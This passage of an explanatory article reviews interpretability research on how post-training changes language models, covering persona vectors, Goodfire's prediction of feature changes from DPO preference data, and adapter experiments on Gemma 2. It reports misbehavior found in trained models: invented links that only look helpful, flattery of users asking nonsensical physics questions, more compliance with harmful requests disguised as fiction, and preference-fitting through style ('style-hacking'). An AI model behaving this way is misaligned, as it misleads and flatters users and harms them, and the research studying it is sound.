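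Anthropic also found a way to test whether training changes a model partly by shifting its activations along a vector. The researchers added the vector for a bad trait while the model trained on data that would normally instill that trait. The model acquired less of the trait, apparently because the researchers had already supplied the shift that training would otherwise have produced. Its general abilities hardly suffered, whereas subtracting the vector after training made the model less capable. During this kind of training, the "evil" reading is high because the researchers are adding to it, but the finished model is less evil than it would otherwise have been. A rise during training is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the developers were altering the activations.

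When a reply scores high for hallucination or sycophancy, the model is actually hallucinating or being sycophantic, but a reply that scores as evil may only describe unethical acts, as in the steering experiments.

Using the same vector before and after training assumes that it keeps its effect. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this for four traits in the open model OLMo 3 7B. Vectors extracted early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant. But the same reading may not correspond to the same amount of the trait at every stage.

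### Predicting rises from preference data

Persona vectors require someone to choose a trait in advance. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire tried to predict which features would rise, without choosing traits first. They studied Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 pairs of chosen and rejected replies.

They ran an SAE over the replies and grouped features that tend to be active together. For pair $i$ and a group of features $R$, the preference signal is

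$$u_i = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{g \in R} \Big(\mathbf{1}[c_{i,g} > \tau] - \mathbf{1}[r_{i,g} > \tau]\Big)$$

Here $c_{i,g}$ and $r_{i,g}$ are how often feature $g$ fires on the chosen and the rejected reply, and $\tau$ is a small threshold. Each bracketed condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a feature adds 1 if it passes the threshold only in the chosen reply, subtracts 1 if it passes only in the rejected reply, and otherwise adds nothing. If the signal is positive across the data, training should raise that group of features.

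Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the pairs with DPO and compared features in the replies it wrote before and after training. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed (an R² of 0.9). A second method, which predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. The researchers expected it to do worse because many of these kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data.

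Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, describes this as predicting which behaviors training will amplify, but the R² figures compare one set of feature readings with another. Suppose the chosen replies in a dataset say "to be honest" more often than the rejected ones. The method would predict a rise in features for that phrase, the trained model would use it more, and the prediction would count as a success whether or not the model had become more truthful. Many of the groups the first method found concern formatting, standard refusal phrases or the typical tone of an assistant.

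The team did measure behavior separately for some of the predicted changes. Dolci includes pairs in which the chosen reply helps with a dangerous request disguised as fiction and the rejected reply refuses. As expected, models complied with harmful requests more often on standard safety tests after DPO, a change in behavior that the researchers had traced to particular examples in the data.

Invented links are a good example of a misleading rise. After DPO, the model gave many more links when users asked for resources on sensitive topics. Features for links and support resources could easily be labeled "helpful references", and a rise in them would look like progress. When the researchers inspected the links, almost all were invented. Goodfire concludes that the model had learned what helpfulness looks like. The replies had become less useful even though they contained more links.

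Sycophancy also rose after DPO, but in a very specific setting. The model praised users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical physics questions, which the earlier version had answered neutrally. The two versions scored about the same on general sycophancy tests, and an average over ordinary conversations would probably not show the rise. A judge model scored how much each reply praised the user, so the score measured sycophantic behavior.

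Bhalla and colleagues also tried to control what the model learned, by changing the reward $r$ for a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, s(x, y)$$

The score $s$ measures how strongly a feature or direction is present in the reply, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. Reversing the sign rewards the feature instead of discouraging it. With a score for refusal, this made models with 7 to 70 billion parameters refuse more harmful requests, in most cases without making them refuse more harmless ones. This is good evidence that the models' behavior changed, because it comes from testing the finished models on requests rather than from the score used in training. The same family of methods did not reliably reduce the physics sycophancy.

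The researchers also tried to strengthen refusal by steering the model while it learned from the chosen replies. After this training, the same amount of the refusal direction produced fewer refusals than before. Recomputing the direction from the trained model restored only part of the lost effect. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to work around the steering. A refusal feature could therefore become more active during training but influence refusals less than before.

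### Style features and alignment features

If human preferences favor well-presented answers, preference training may raise features for presentation more than features for honesty or safety. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, built an experiment to measure this. They left the weights of Gemma 2 unchanged and trained a small added network, called an adapter, that could act only by raising or lowering SAE features at one layer. The adapter reads the activation $x$ and picks an amount $v_i$ for each feature, which gives

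$$x' = x + \sum_i v_i\, d_i$$

Everything the adapter learns from the preference data is visible as a list of feature changes. A language model sorted the features by their descriptions. "Alignment" features concern subjects such as ethics, safety and honesty, and "style" features concern things such as punctuation, lists and markup.

To see which features the adapter relied on, Ferrao and colleagues canceled its changes to one category at a time and measured the training loss, which is lower when the model favors the preferred replies more clearly:

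| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in alignment features' share of active features | −44% | −54% |
| Change in style features' share of active features | +155% | +256% |
| Loss with the full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss without its changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Loss without its changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Loss without either | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Per feature, style features affected the loss about 37 times as much as alignment features in the smaller model and between five and six times as much in the larger one. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking" because the adapter fits the preference data largely through presentation.

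The last row shows that alignment features matter more than the single removals suggest. In the 9-billion-parameter model, canceling the changes to alignment features raises the loss by 0.21 if the style changes are still in place, but by 0.89 if the style changes have already been canceled. The two categories apparently can partly substitute for each other, so removing one at a time understates the contribution of both. The sorting is also imperfect, since it agreed only moderately with human raters and relied on descriptions, which can leave out what a feature does.

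The numbers in the table don't measure behavior. The study's best evidence about behavior is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions. Although the share of alignment features fell by around half, scores rose slightly, from 55.8 to 56.1 in the smaller model and from 61.0 to 62.1 in the larger one. When the researchers trained new adapters that couldn't change style features, scores rose further, to 60.1 and 62.8. The smaller model's score rose even though its new adapter fit the preference data much less well, with a loss of 3.90.

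The adapters also damaged the models. The larger model's win rate in a comparison of open-ended answers fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its score on a mathematics test fell from 75.7 to zero. Preference training that adjusted all the weights under the same objective raised the smaller model's truthfulness score to 61.4 but lowered the larger model's to 59.4. The adapter results are therefore better evidence of what the preference data rewards than of how ordinary training on that data affects a model's honesty.
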